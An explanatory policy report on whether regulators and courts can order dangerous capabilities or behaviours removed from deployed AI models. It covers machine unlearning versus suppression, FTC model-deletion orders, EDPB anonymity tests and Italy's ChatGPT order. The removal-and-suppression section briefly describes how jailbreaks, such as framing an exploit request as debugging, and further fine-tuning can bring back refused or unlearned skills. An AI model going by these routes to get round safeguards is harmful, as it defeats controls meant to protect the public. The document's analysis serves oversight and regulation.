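# Can regulators order dangerous capabilities or behaviours removed from deployed AI models?

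## What it means to remove something from an AI model

Regulators and courts have begun to order changes to AI models that the public already uses. The United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has made companies destroy models built on misused data. In March 2026 a court in Amsterdam barred xAI from letting its chatbot Grok produce images that undress real people without their permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to two of its models. None of these orders required a company to remove a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a virus, from a model while keeping the rest of it working.

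An order to remove a dangerous capability or behaviour from a deployed AI model raises three questions: whether any law empowers an agency or a court to issue it, whether engineers can carry it out, and whether an outsider could tell if they had. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a survey of the technical tools that regulation depends on, lists deleting models and what they have learned as one open problem, and checking a model's properties as another.

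### How training puts a skill into a model

A programmer can remove a function from ordinary software by finding and deleting the instructions for it, but nobody writes the instructions of a modern AI model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models as layers of simple connected units that process text, images or other data. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A language model, for instance, has to predict the next word in a passage. If the next word after "water boils at 100 degrees" is "Celsius" and the model gave it a low probability, the algorithm changes a great many weights very slightly to raise that probability. After an enormous number of such corrections, the weights produce fluent text. They also encode much of the chemistry,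 law and programming in the training text, because information about those subjects improves the predictions.

Pre-training, the first stage of building a model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers, or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Finally, they build a system around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing. A company ordered to remove something can therefore change the data, the weights or the software around the weights. The choice matters a great deal if someone else obtains the weights, because they can then run and alter the model.

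If a regulator wants bioweapons knowledge removed from an AI model, there is no file to delete. The weights that help the model complete a sentence about growing a dangerous bacterium also help with sentences about yoghurt, vaccines and sewage treatment because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out, hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, concludes that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a particular piece of information in a model's weights as one would a database entry.

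*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment in pruning, or disabling, selected model weights. Pruning the weights most responsible for writing harmful content removed much of that tendency and left the models useful. But when the researchers pruned the weights most responsible for answering 1,000 trivia questions, factual recall and harmful generation declined in proportion. This suggests that the tendency to write harmful text sits in a fairly separate set of weights, while factual knowledge does not and is therefore harder to remove without damaging other abilities. The paper leaves open the possibility that some other capabilities could be removed without such damage.

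Developers can also plan for removal. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology changed only a reserved set of weights, then set those weights to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with modules that the developer can switch on or off. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started from finished models, moved hazardous knowledge into parts they had added, then removed those parts. Developers don't usually build models with removable parts, though a regulator could in principle ask them to. A model already on the market will usually have no such part.

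### Five things an order can target

- An order can cover training data, the examples from which a developer built a model. In 2019 the FTC required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the personal information it had collected, as Margot Kaminski recounts in the legal review journal Jotwell (2025). Deleting a dataset does nothing to a model that has already trained on it.
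- It can cover the whole model. The Cambridge Analytica order also reached any algorithm that originated, even in part, from that information. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.
- It can cover a capability: what a model can do under some prompt, tool or further training, whether or not it does so in normal use. An example would be an order that Anthropic make its Mythos models unable to find and exploit software flaws. The Commerce Department's June order did not go that far.
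- It can cover a behaviour: what a model does in use, measured as how often it does it under stated conditions. The Amsterdam court's order against Grok is of this kind. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) quotes its ban on "generating and/or distributing" the images.
- It can cover people's access to the model. The June letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

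What a company has to prove depends on whether an order targets a capability or a behaviour. If Grok turns down a fair sample of undressing requests, that is good evidence about its behaviour but weak evidence about its capability, since a single cleverly worded prompt that works would show that the capability is still there. Orders can also combine targets. The Amsterdam court backed up its ban on a behaviour with a restriction on access, barring xAI from offering Grok on the social network X for as long as the company was in breach.

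### Removal and suppression

Removing a capability takes it out of the model's weights, while suppressing it leaves it in the weights but stops it from showing in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model will, when asked, write code that exploits a flaw in a widely used file-transfer program to take over any server running it, and a regulator orders the developer to put an end to this.

The developer might fine-tune the model on many requests for the attack, each followed by a refusal. The model then refuses when an ordinary user asks for the attack. But the weights still encode how the attack works, and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, may bring it out. For example, a user might present the request as a debugging exercise for the program's maintainers. Anyone who holds the weights can also try to train the refusal away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review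 of research on the inner workings of models, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain.

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a thief who copied them would get the model without the filter. The developer puts a classifier, a smaller AI system, between the user and the model to block requests or answers that look like attacks. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, which it reserved for vetted organisations, are the same underlying model. On Fable 5, classifiers catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards on Mythos 5. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, even though Anthropic called the underlying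 model the world's strongest at cybersecurity. The November 2026 successors are set up the same way, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the differences in their scores to the safeguards on the public version.

Machine unlearning does change the weights. In one common approach, further training pushes the invented model towards useless output on texts about the flaw while keeping its performance on everything else as steady as possible. The model may then fail to write the attack however the user asks, but its answers alone don't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. Jin and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning restored most of the hazardous biology knowledge that the best conventional method had seemed to erase, an effect known as relearning. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning in text and image generators as suppression, because it makes an output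 less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model can never produce it.

The last option is to delete every document about the flaw from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning. It is expensive, often prohibitively so for the largest models, but documents that were actually left out cannot have shaped the new weights. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also reports that filtering data before training resists later fine-tuning better than unlearning does. But the new model may still produce the attack. If it reads code well enough, it can find the flaw in the program's source. It can also reason from a public description of the flaw that a user pastes in or that it finds on the web.

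A customer who typed the plain request into each of the four versions would probably see no attack from any of them. The differences appear when someone tries harder, trains the weights further, or supplies the missing information.

### Why deleting data is a poor guide to deleting a skill

Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a broad right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked whether a company could honour such a request without rebuilding its whole model. Personal data have an identifiable source, so a company can search its dataset for a name, an account or a face. Bogen and colleagues show that even personal data can be hard to define and remove. An erasure request for photographs might or might not include those where the person stands in the background,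 and a model that has seen many phone numbers may generate one that its developer deleted.

A hazardous skill often has no such source. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which can be used to derive formulas for toxic molecules even though every page of the textbook is harmless. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these abilities to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic also tested Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are used in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The models outperformed specialised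 protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

It is hard to say which training data a developer should delete to remove a capability. If a developer deleted every published attack on software, a capable model could still work out new ones from programming manuals and source code. Deleting those too would ruin the model for ordinary customers and for defenders, who need the same skill as attackers to find the flaws they repair. Image generators have the same problem. CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed images, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those images included people's own snapshots of the character.

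Leaving data out of training still has some value. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites emerging evidence that it may work better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to build weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This may be because weapons work depends on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, whereas offensive text is common. If so, leaving data out should work best against skills that depend on rare knowledge and least well against skills, like hacking, that a model can assemble from general ability. How far this holds is unsettled, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has classified as benign.

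Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this to the old hope of building a personal computer that could run every program except the harmful ones. They also wrote in 2024 that technical methods were unlikely to improve much soon. The removable model parts built since then give some reason to be less pessimistic, but they don't prevent a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

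### Who gives the orders, and in what form

Agencies, courts and ministers have all issued orders of the kinds listed above. An agency such as the FTC often acts through a consent order, which is a settlement that binds the company like a ruling. The company usually doesn't admit fault. Because the parties settle, judges rarely examine the remedy, and Kaminski notes that model deletion has barely been litigated.

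A court can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. A preliminary injunction, like the one in Amsterdam, applies before the court has fully decided the case. The Amsterdam injunction carries a penalty of €100,000 per day of breach, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. Ministers can act faster where a statute gives them the power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter to Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, and the models were unavailable within hours.

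Product-safety law adds withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product, and recall, which also takes back or disables what is already in use. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities order both for AI systems. The legal scholar Christina Lee, in an article that Kaminski reviews, argues that the FTC has been using a single remedy for two purposes. One is to strip a company of what it gained from unlawful data. The other is to take a harmful product off the market, as when the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition, and this is closer to a recall. A recall requires a pattern of hazardous defect but no proof of wrongdoing, and it can start with a warning label or a minor repair. Recall is the better fit for a dangerous skill that a model picked up from lawful and harmless data, because the regulator has no unlawful data to point to.

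## United States orders to delete models built on misused data

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models or algorithms in at least seven cases since 2019. In six, it objected to how a company had collected or handled people's data. In the seventh, against Rite Aid, it objected mainly to what an AI system did to shoppers.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Models and algorithms to destroy |
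|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Told Facebook users that an app would collect no identifying details, then collected them | Any that originated, even partly, from the app's data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had left | Any developed, even partly, from users' biometric data |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected data from children under 13 without proper notice to parents or their consent | Any developed, even partly, from the children's data |
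| Edmodo (2023) | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent and kept it too long | Any developed, even partly, from children's data that no parent or school had authorised |
| Ring (2023) | Let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos and left cameras open to hackers | Any derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid (2023–24) | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Any derived, even partly, from images gathered through the system |
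| Avast (2024) | Sold records of people's web browsing while promising to protect their privacy | Any that its subsidiary Jumpshot had derived from those records |

### Cambridge Analytica and the trouble with certificates

Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell political campaigns a way to predict voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. Survey firms paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and give an app access to their Facebook profiles. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher working with the company, used the answers and page likes to train an algorithm that could score the personalities of people who had never taken the survey. The app collected data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users, and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. In the *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), Commissioner Noah Phillips found that the company had deceived the users, because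 the app promised not to download any identifiable information and then recorded their Facebook IDs.

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, issued on 25 November 2019, required the company to destroy both the profiles and the scoring algorithm within ten days of the order's effective date. Deleting only the profiles would have let it keep the algorithm. The company had thirty days to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it.

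That list mattered because an earlier deletion had been incomplete. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections, a Cambridge Analytica affiliate, certified that they had done so, but even an honest certificate covers only the copies its signer controls. Phillips found in 2019 that other people or companies still held the data, or models based on it.

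Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the Commission ruled by default. This is the only one of the seven orders that was not a settlement, but nobody argued the company's side. Phillips relied on the Commission's general power to order a company to stop deceptive practices and to word the order broadly enough to prevent similar ones. He did not separately explain why that power extends to ordering the destruction of an algorithm.

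### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and also did business as Paravision, which sells facial recognition to companies and governments. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the FTC alleged that the company said it would not apply facial recognition to users' photos unless they turned it on, but gave only some users that choice, including those in Illinois and Texas. The FTC also accused it of deceiving users about what happened to their photos after they deactivated their accounts.

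Earlier settlements often let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the new remedy of deleting the algorithms to making a company hand over money it had earned by deception. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra wrote that the FTC should deprive wrongdoers of technologies they had built by unlawfully collecting Americans' facial data.

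Later orders reused the Everalbum order's key term, "Affected Work Product". The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines it as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that Everalbum had collected from Ever users. Biometric information includes pictures and descriptions of a person's face or body.

Because the definition includes models built only "in part" from Ever photos, the FTC doesn't have to show how much a particular photo contributed to a model. That would be nearly impossible, since nobody can determine it from the weights. The definition covers a model even if only one of the millions of photos used to build it came from Ever and the rest were lawful. It also covers photos from users who had agreed to facial recognition, but the company could keep a user's face embedding, a string of numbers that software computes from a face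 to compare it with others, if the user gave express consent within 90 days.

The wording is less clear about successor models. Suppose Everalbum had used an affected model to label a new set of lawfully bought photos, then trained a second model on those labels. The second model would have learned from the first without processing any Ever photos itself. The FTC could argue that it was still developed "in part" from Ever users' faces, but the company could dispute that. AI developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against a current model would need to specify whether it covers models trained this way.

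The order set three deadlines, running from its issue in May 2021:

- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who had not consented
- 90 days to delete every affected model or algorithm

The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The statement about the models did not have to list them or explain how the company had found them. The order did not require any model to be tested or an outside inspector to be involved.

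The company could keep anything that a government agency, a court or the rules on preserving evidence required it to keep, but it had to describe what it was keeping and name the agency or law responsible. Once the duty ended, it had thirty days to swear that the material was gone. A company may therefore lawfully keep a model it has been ordered to delete for as long as a lawsuit requires it.

The order let the FTC check compliance by demanding further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interviewing employees who agreed to talk, and sending staff posing as customers. The company also had to file a report after a year, describing in detail whether and how it had followed each part of the order. The order runs for at least twenty years, and each breach can bring a civil penalty.

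The deletion clause does not require the company to retrieve copies from customers. It binds the company, its staff, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It would probably not bind a business that had already installed an affected model on its own servers and had no part in any breach.

### What Paravision's compliance report proves

Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. Its compliance report is public because the World Privacy Forum, a research group, asked for it. The group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* quotes a letter of 6 May 2021 in which the FTC promised to publish the report with trade secrets blacked out. Otherwise, people would have had to file freedom-of-information requests to see it.

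Doug Aley, Paravision's chief executive, swore to the report on 5 May 2022. In its only sentence about deletion, Paravision states that it "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data" that the order covered. The report doesn't reproduce those statements. Its only exhibit is a stack of dated forms on which employees acknowledged receiving a copy of the order. The report doesn't show which models the company destroyed, how many there were or where it had kept them.

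The report does put a named executive at risk of prosecution if the statement is false. In the report, Paravision also said that it had trained the models it was selling in 2022 only on public datasets, data from employees who had agreed in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area who had to obtain consent. It said that none of the technology it sold had been trained on data from Ever.

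An outsider has to trust that Paravision traced every model with some Ever data in its history, including experimental versions and backups. It is also unclear from the report whether the newer models had learned anything from the older ones, and whether any customer was still running an affected version. The FTC may know more, since it received the original statements and could have asked for records, but the public document describes no inspection.

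The order also seems to have done the company little harm. A Paravision spokesperson told The Register, in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that in September 2020 the company had released a new face recognition model that used no Ever users' data. The FTC announced the settlement months later, and the spokesperson said the order "mirrors the course we had already set". Everalbum is therefore good evidence that a company can cope with deleting a model once it has a replacement, but much weaker evidence of how a company would behave if the model were its main product and it had nothing else to sell.

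### Children's apps, doorbells and browsing records

Kurbo was a weight-management app that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran for children and teenagers. According to the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, the companies agreed in 2022 to pay $1.5 million, and Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that they had marketed the service for children as young as eight. The settlement also required them to destroy models built on the children's data, as Pozza (2022) explains in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*. They had 90 days to destroy the models and swear that they had done so.

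The companies may have had nothing to destroy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC never alleged that the companies had trained a model on the data, and that nobody had identified any affected work product. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* likewise found no indication of which algorithms the clause would cover, if any. WW could have complied by searching its systems, finding nothing and swearing to that. The clause may still have been a sensible precaution, since WW was better placed than the FTC to know what it had built. But the Kurbo case is weak evidence that the FTC can make a company give up a working model.

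Edmodo, an online platform for schools, had relied on teachers to obtain parents' consent. The proposed order attached to the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) again gave the company 90 days to destroy affected models and swear that it had done so. It covered only models built on children's data that neither a parent nor a school had authorised, a narrower definition than Everalbum's. The order suspended the $6 million penalty based on the company's sworn financial statements.

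The Edmodo order required much better evidence about data than about models. For the data, the company had to report how many accounts it had notified and how many had given consent, refused or not replied, which an investigator could check against its records. For the models, it only had to confirm that it had destroyed them. A future order could fix this by requiring a list of every model trained since the unlawful collection began, with the datasets used for each. The Department of Justice and the FTC did have stronger powers to investigate than under the Everalbum order, because they could require Edmodo to answer questions under oath in depositions.

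Ring, Amazon's maker of doorbells and home cameras, settled with the FTC in 2023 under a federal court order, without admitting or denying the allegations (FTC, 2023). According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring*, Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete recordings that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development, along with any models developed from that work. The FTC said the remedy covered models and algorithms derived from videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed. This boundary is easier to apply than Everalbum's because annotation usually leaves files showing which recordings people worked on.

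The FTC took a different approach to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) reports that Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and could not use such data to train its algorithms. A ban on future training lets a product keep running but doesn't remove what an existing model has already learned.

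Avast promised that its antivirus software would protect people's privacy, but the FTC alleged that the company had collected their browsing histories and sold them through Jumpshot, a subsidiary it closed in 2020. In 2024 Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing data for advertising, and delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot and the products or algorithms Jumpshot had made from it.

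The FTC's deletion orders have typically come after the company stopped operating the product. By the time they arrived, Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Everalbum had shut its photo app and Rite Aid had stopped using its facial recognition system. These cases show that companies will sign deletion orders, but not what happens when an agency tries to take away a model that millions of people are using.

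### Rite Aid, and deletion because of harm

As Christina Lee argues, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models both because the data was ill-gotten and because the products were harmful. The reason for the deletion matters most when the company wants to build a replacement.

If the only problem was the data, the company can train a new model on lawful data and sell the same ability again, as Paravision did. In its 2022 report, Paravision said its face recognition ranked among the best in the world. The FTC had no reason to object, because its order was never meant to stop the company from recognising faces. But if the problem is what the model can do, such as design a virus, a replacement trained on lawful data may be just as dangerous.

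Rite Aid is the closest precedent for the second kind of case. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acted on them by following customers, searching them, accusing them in front of others or calling the police. In one five-day period, the system issued more than 900 alerts across over 130 stores, all for the same person. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it.

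Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also agreed to delete the images it had gathered through the system and any models derived from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. If it later used another automated system to monitor customers' faces or bodies, it would have to test the system and control the risks, or stop using it if it couldn't.

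The deletion clause depended on where a model's data came from, so on its own it would not have stopped Rite Aid from buying a similar system that a vendor had trained on other people's faces. The five-year ban prevented this. For a regulator worried about a hazardous capability, the most useful part of the order is probably the condition on later systems, because it depends on whether the company can control the harm, not on where the data came from.

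The comparison with Rite Aid is limited because the company used the facial recognition system but didn't develop it, and a retailer can stop using such a system without changing the model's weights. The harm to identifiable customers had also already happened, whereas a regulator who fears that a language model could help someone build a weapon may have to act before anyone is harmed.

### The legal footing

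The FTC's main authority is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test that Phillips applied, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were deception cases. The FTC called Rite Aid's use of facial recognition unfair. The Kurbo and Edmodo cases rested largely on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which also allows fines for a first violation.

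The FTC can enforce these laws in two ways. It can hold its own proceeding and issue a cease-and-desist order under Section 5, as it did with Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. Or it can ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act, as the government did with Edmodo.

In April 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the second route in AMG Capital Management v. FTC. The FTC had won an order requiring a payday lender to repay borrowers about $1.3 billion. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) lets a court issue an injunction but not make a defendant pay back money. The FTC can still issue its own cease-and-desist orders. It can also seek refunds through Section 19 of the Act, which applies when a company breaks certain rules or, after a cease-and-desist order, when it has acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

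AMG Capital stopped the FTC from using Section 13(b) to obtain money, but it does not forbid orders to destroy a model. The FTC finalised the Everalbum order two weeks after the ruling. However, the Court also described Section 13(b) as concerned with preventing future violations, not making up for past ones. A company could use that to contest deletion in court, particularly if the FTC defends deletion as Slaughter did, by equating it with surrendering ill-gotten money. The FTC would do better to argue that the company would go on exploiting the unlawfully collected data every time it used the model. That argument works well for Cambridge Analytica's personality scores but badly for Kurbo, where nobody had shown that a model existed.

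None of the seven orders came out of a contested case. Cambridge Analytica defaulted, and the other companies settled. Settling also closes off later review. Everalbum gave up its right to challenge the order in court as part of its agreement with the FTC, and Edmodo gave up its right to appeal. Courts have therefore barely tested the remedy. A company with a valuable model could argue, among other things, that destroying a whole model over a small share of its data is disproportionate, or that the order is too vague to enforce, which is why an appeals court threw out the FTC's data-security order against the laboratory LabMD in 2018.

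### The FTC since January 2025

The FTC was still using the remedy in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it finalised an order against the location-data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. The order required them to delete past location data and the products developed from it, unless they obtained people's consent or made the data anonymous.

The new administration was more worried that regulation would hold AI back. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant.

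The Rytr order came closer than the seven deletion orders to banning a single function, though it did not require the company to destroy a model. Rytr offered a tool for writing customer reviews, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that subscribers could use it to produce unlimited fake reviews. The order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. Rytr could comply by withdrawing the tool, even if the underlying language model could still write a review on request.

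Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the FTC in January 2025, had voted against the original Rytr order. He objected that it treated a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The Commission later set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation. That decision doesn't bind a court or a later Commission, and fake reviews are a much smaller danger than a cyberattack or an engineered virus. Still, an FTC that wanted to order a company to remove a hazardous capability from a model would now have to explain why possible misuse justified that order but not the one against Rytr.

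## Deletion rulings in data-protection and copyright law

The FTC had to rely on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices to order model deletion. European data-protection law explicitly lets authorities order erasure, but only of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An authority that wants to order a model erased must therefore first determine whether the model contains such data. Courts hearing copyright claims have faced a similar question about whether models contain song lyrics.

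### What European law lets an authority order

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, among other cases, when a company has processed personal data unlawfully. Article 58 gives each country's data-protection authority a set of corrective powers. An authority can order a company to:

- bring its use of data into line with the law, in a specified way and by a specified date
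- limit or stop that use, temporarily or for good
- erase personal data and notify those who received them

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Budapest Fovaros IV. Kerulet Ujpest Onkormanyzat Polgarmesteri Hivatala* (2024) that a data-protection authority can order erasure on its own initiative, without waiting for a request. The case concerned residents' data that a Budapest district had gathered while planning pandemic aid.

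Article 58 doesn't mention AI models. In September 2024 Ireland's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, what should happen to a model that a company had trained on personal data it had no right to use. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides authorities but leaves them to judge each case on its facts.

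### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB rejected, as a general rule, the argument that a trained model is anonymous because it is just a set of numbers. Developers have an interest in making this argument because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, where nobody can read it directly but someone may still be able to recover it. A model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice, for example, can never count as anonymous.

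Other models pass the test only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used in training. The authority considers all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, and weighs the cost, the time and the technology available.

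Suppose a model has memorised a doctor's home address and the developer adds a filter that blocks addresses in its answers. The filter may satisfy the part of the GDPR test about queries, but it does not stop someone who holds the weights from extracting the address. The test therefore matches the distinction between removal and suppression fairly closely. It is also harder to pass for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack the downloadable model with unknown methods.

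The developer bears the burden of proof. The EDPB tells authorities to look for records of who tested the model, when and how. They should look for tests that try to make the model repeat its training data, and tests that try to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can treat that failure as a breach in itself.

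Authorities are still building the tools to check such claims themselves. Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026) reports that in February 2026 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, and its partners invited organisations to try PANAME, an open-source library for testing whether personal data can be extracted from a model. The EDPB has also drafted new guidelines on anonymisation, with a public consultation ending on 30 October 2026, according to Europrivacy.

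A regulator worried about a dangerous capability could structure its own test the same way, by checking the model's weights as well as its answers, assuming determined attackers, and making the developer produce the evidence. But it couldn't use the GDPR test itself, because a model that retains no personal data from its training may still be able to hack into a bank.

### When an authority can order a model erased

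The EDPB says that a data-protection authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. The authority has to consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the developer could repair the breach in another way, such as by retraining the model.

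A European authority can therefore order a model deleted, but this is close to a last resort. Unlike the FTC in the Everalbum case, it would have to justify destroying a large model over a small share of its data.

What happens to the model afterwards depends on who runs it and whether it still contains personal data:

- If the developer runs a model that still contains the data, an order to erase the data also prevents the developer from using them in the model. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful.
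- If another company runs the model, the authority asks whether that company checked how the developer had obtained the data. A company can't easily plead ignorance if a court or authority has already published a finding against the developer. The developer may also have to tell the company about an erasure, which gives European law some reach over copies that the FTC's Everalbum order lacked.
- If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, although the authority can still act against the original training.

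If a company unlawfully copied a patients' forum, trained a medical chatbot on it, and then removed every trace of identifiable patients, it could be fined for the training, but the chatbot could still use the medical knowledge from the forum. The FTC, by contrast, has argued that a company should lose whatever it built from misused data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board adopted for consultation in July, focuses on keeping personal data out of training data. Its recommendations include excluding websites that typically hold certain kinds of data, filtering what developers collect, and considering synthetic data instead. These measures are sensible for future models but do not help with models already on the market.

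### Italy's limit on ChatGPT

The Italian authority, the Garante, issued its first order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) describes it as an emergency order that temporarily limited OpenAI's use of personal data. The Garante's concerns included inaccurate answers about people and the lack of any check on users' ages. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives the order's legal basis as the power in Article 58 to limit or ban processing.

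OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The Garante then offered to suspend the limit if OpenAI carried out a list of measures by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more information about its training data, added an age check, and let people object to the use of their data. OpenAI also let people request the erasure of inaccurate information about themselves, but told the Garante that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time.

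The Garante's order got OpenAI to change its service within a month, but the changes were to notices, forms and the sign-up page. The Garante didn't require OpenAI to retrain or delete a model, and the chatbot that returned to Italy was built on the same disputed data.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign, but again did not order deletion. It found that OpenAI had breached several articles, including those on lawfulness, accuracy, transparency and the reporting of data breaches (Chiara, 2025).

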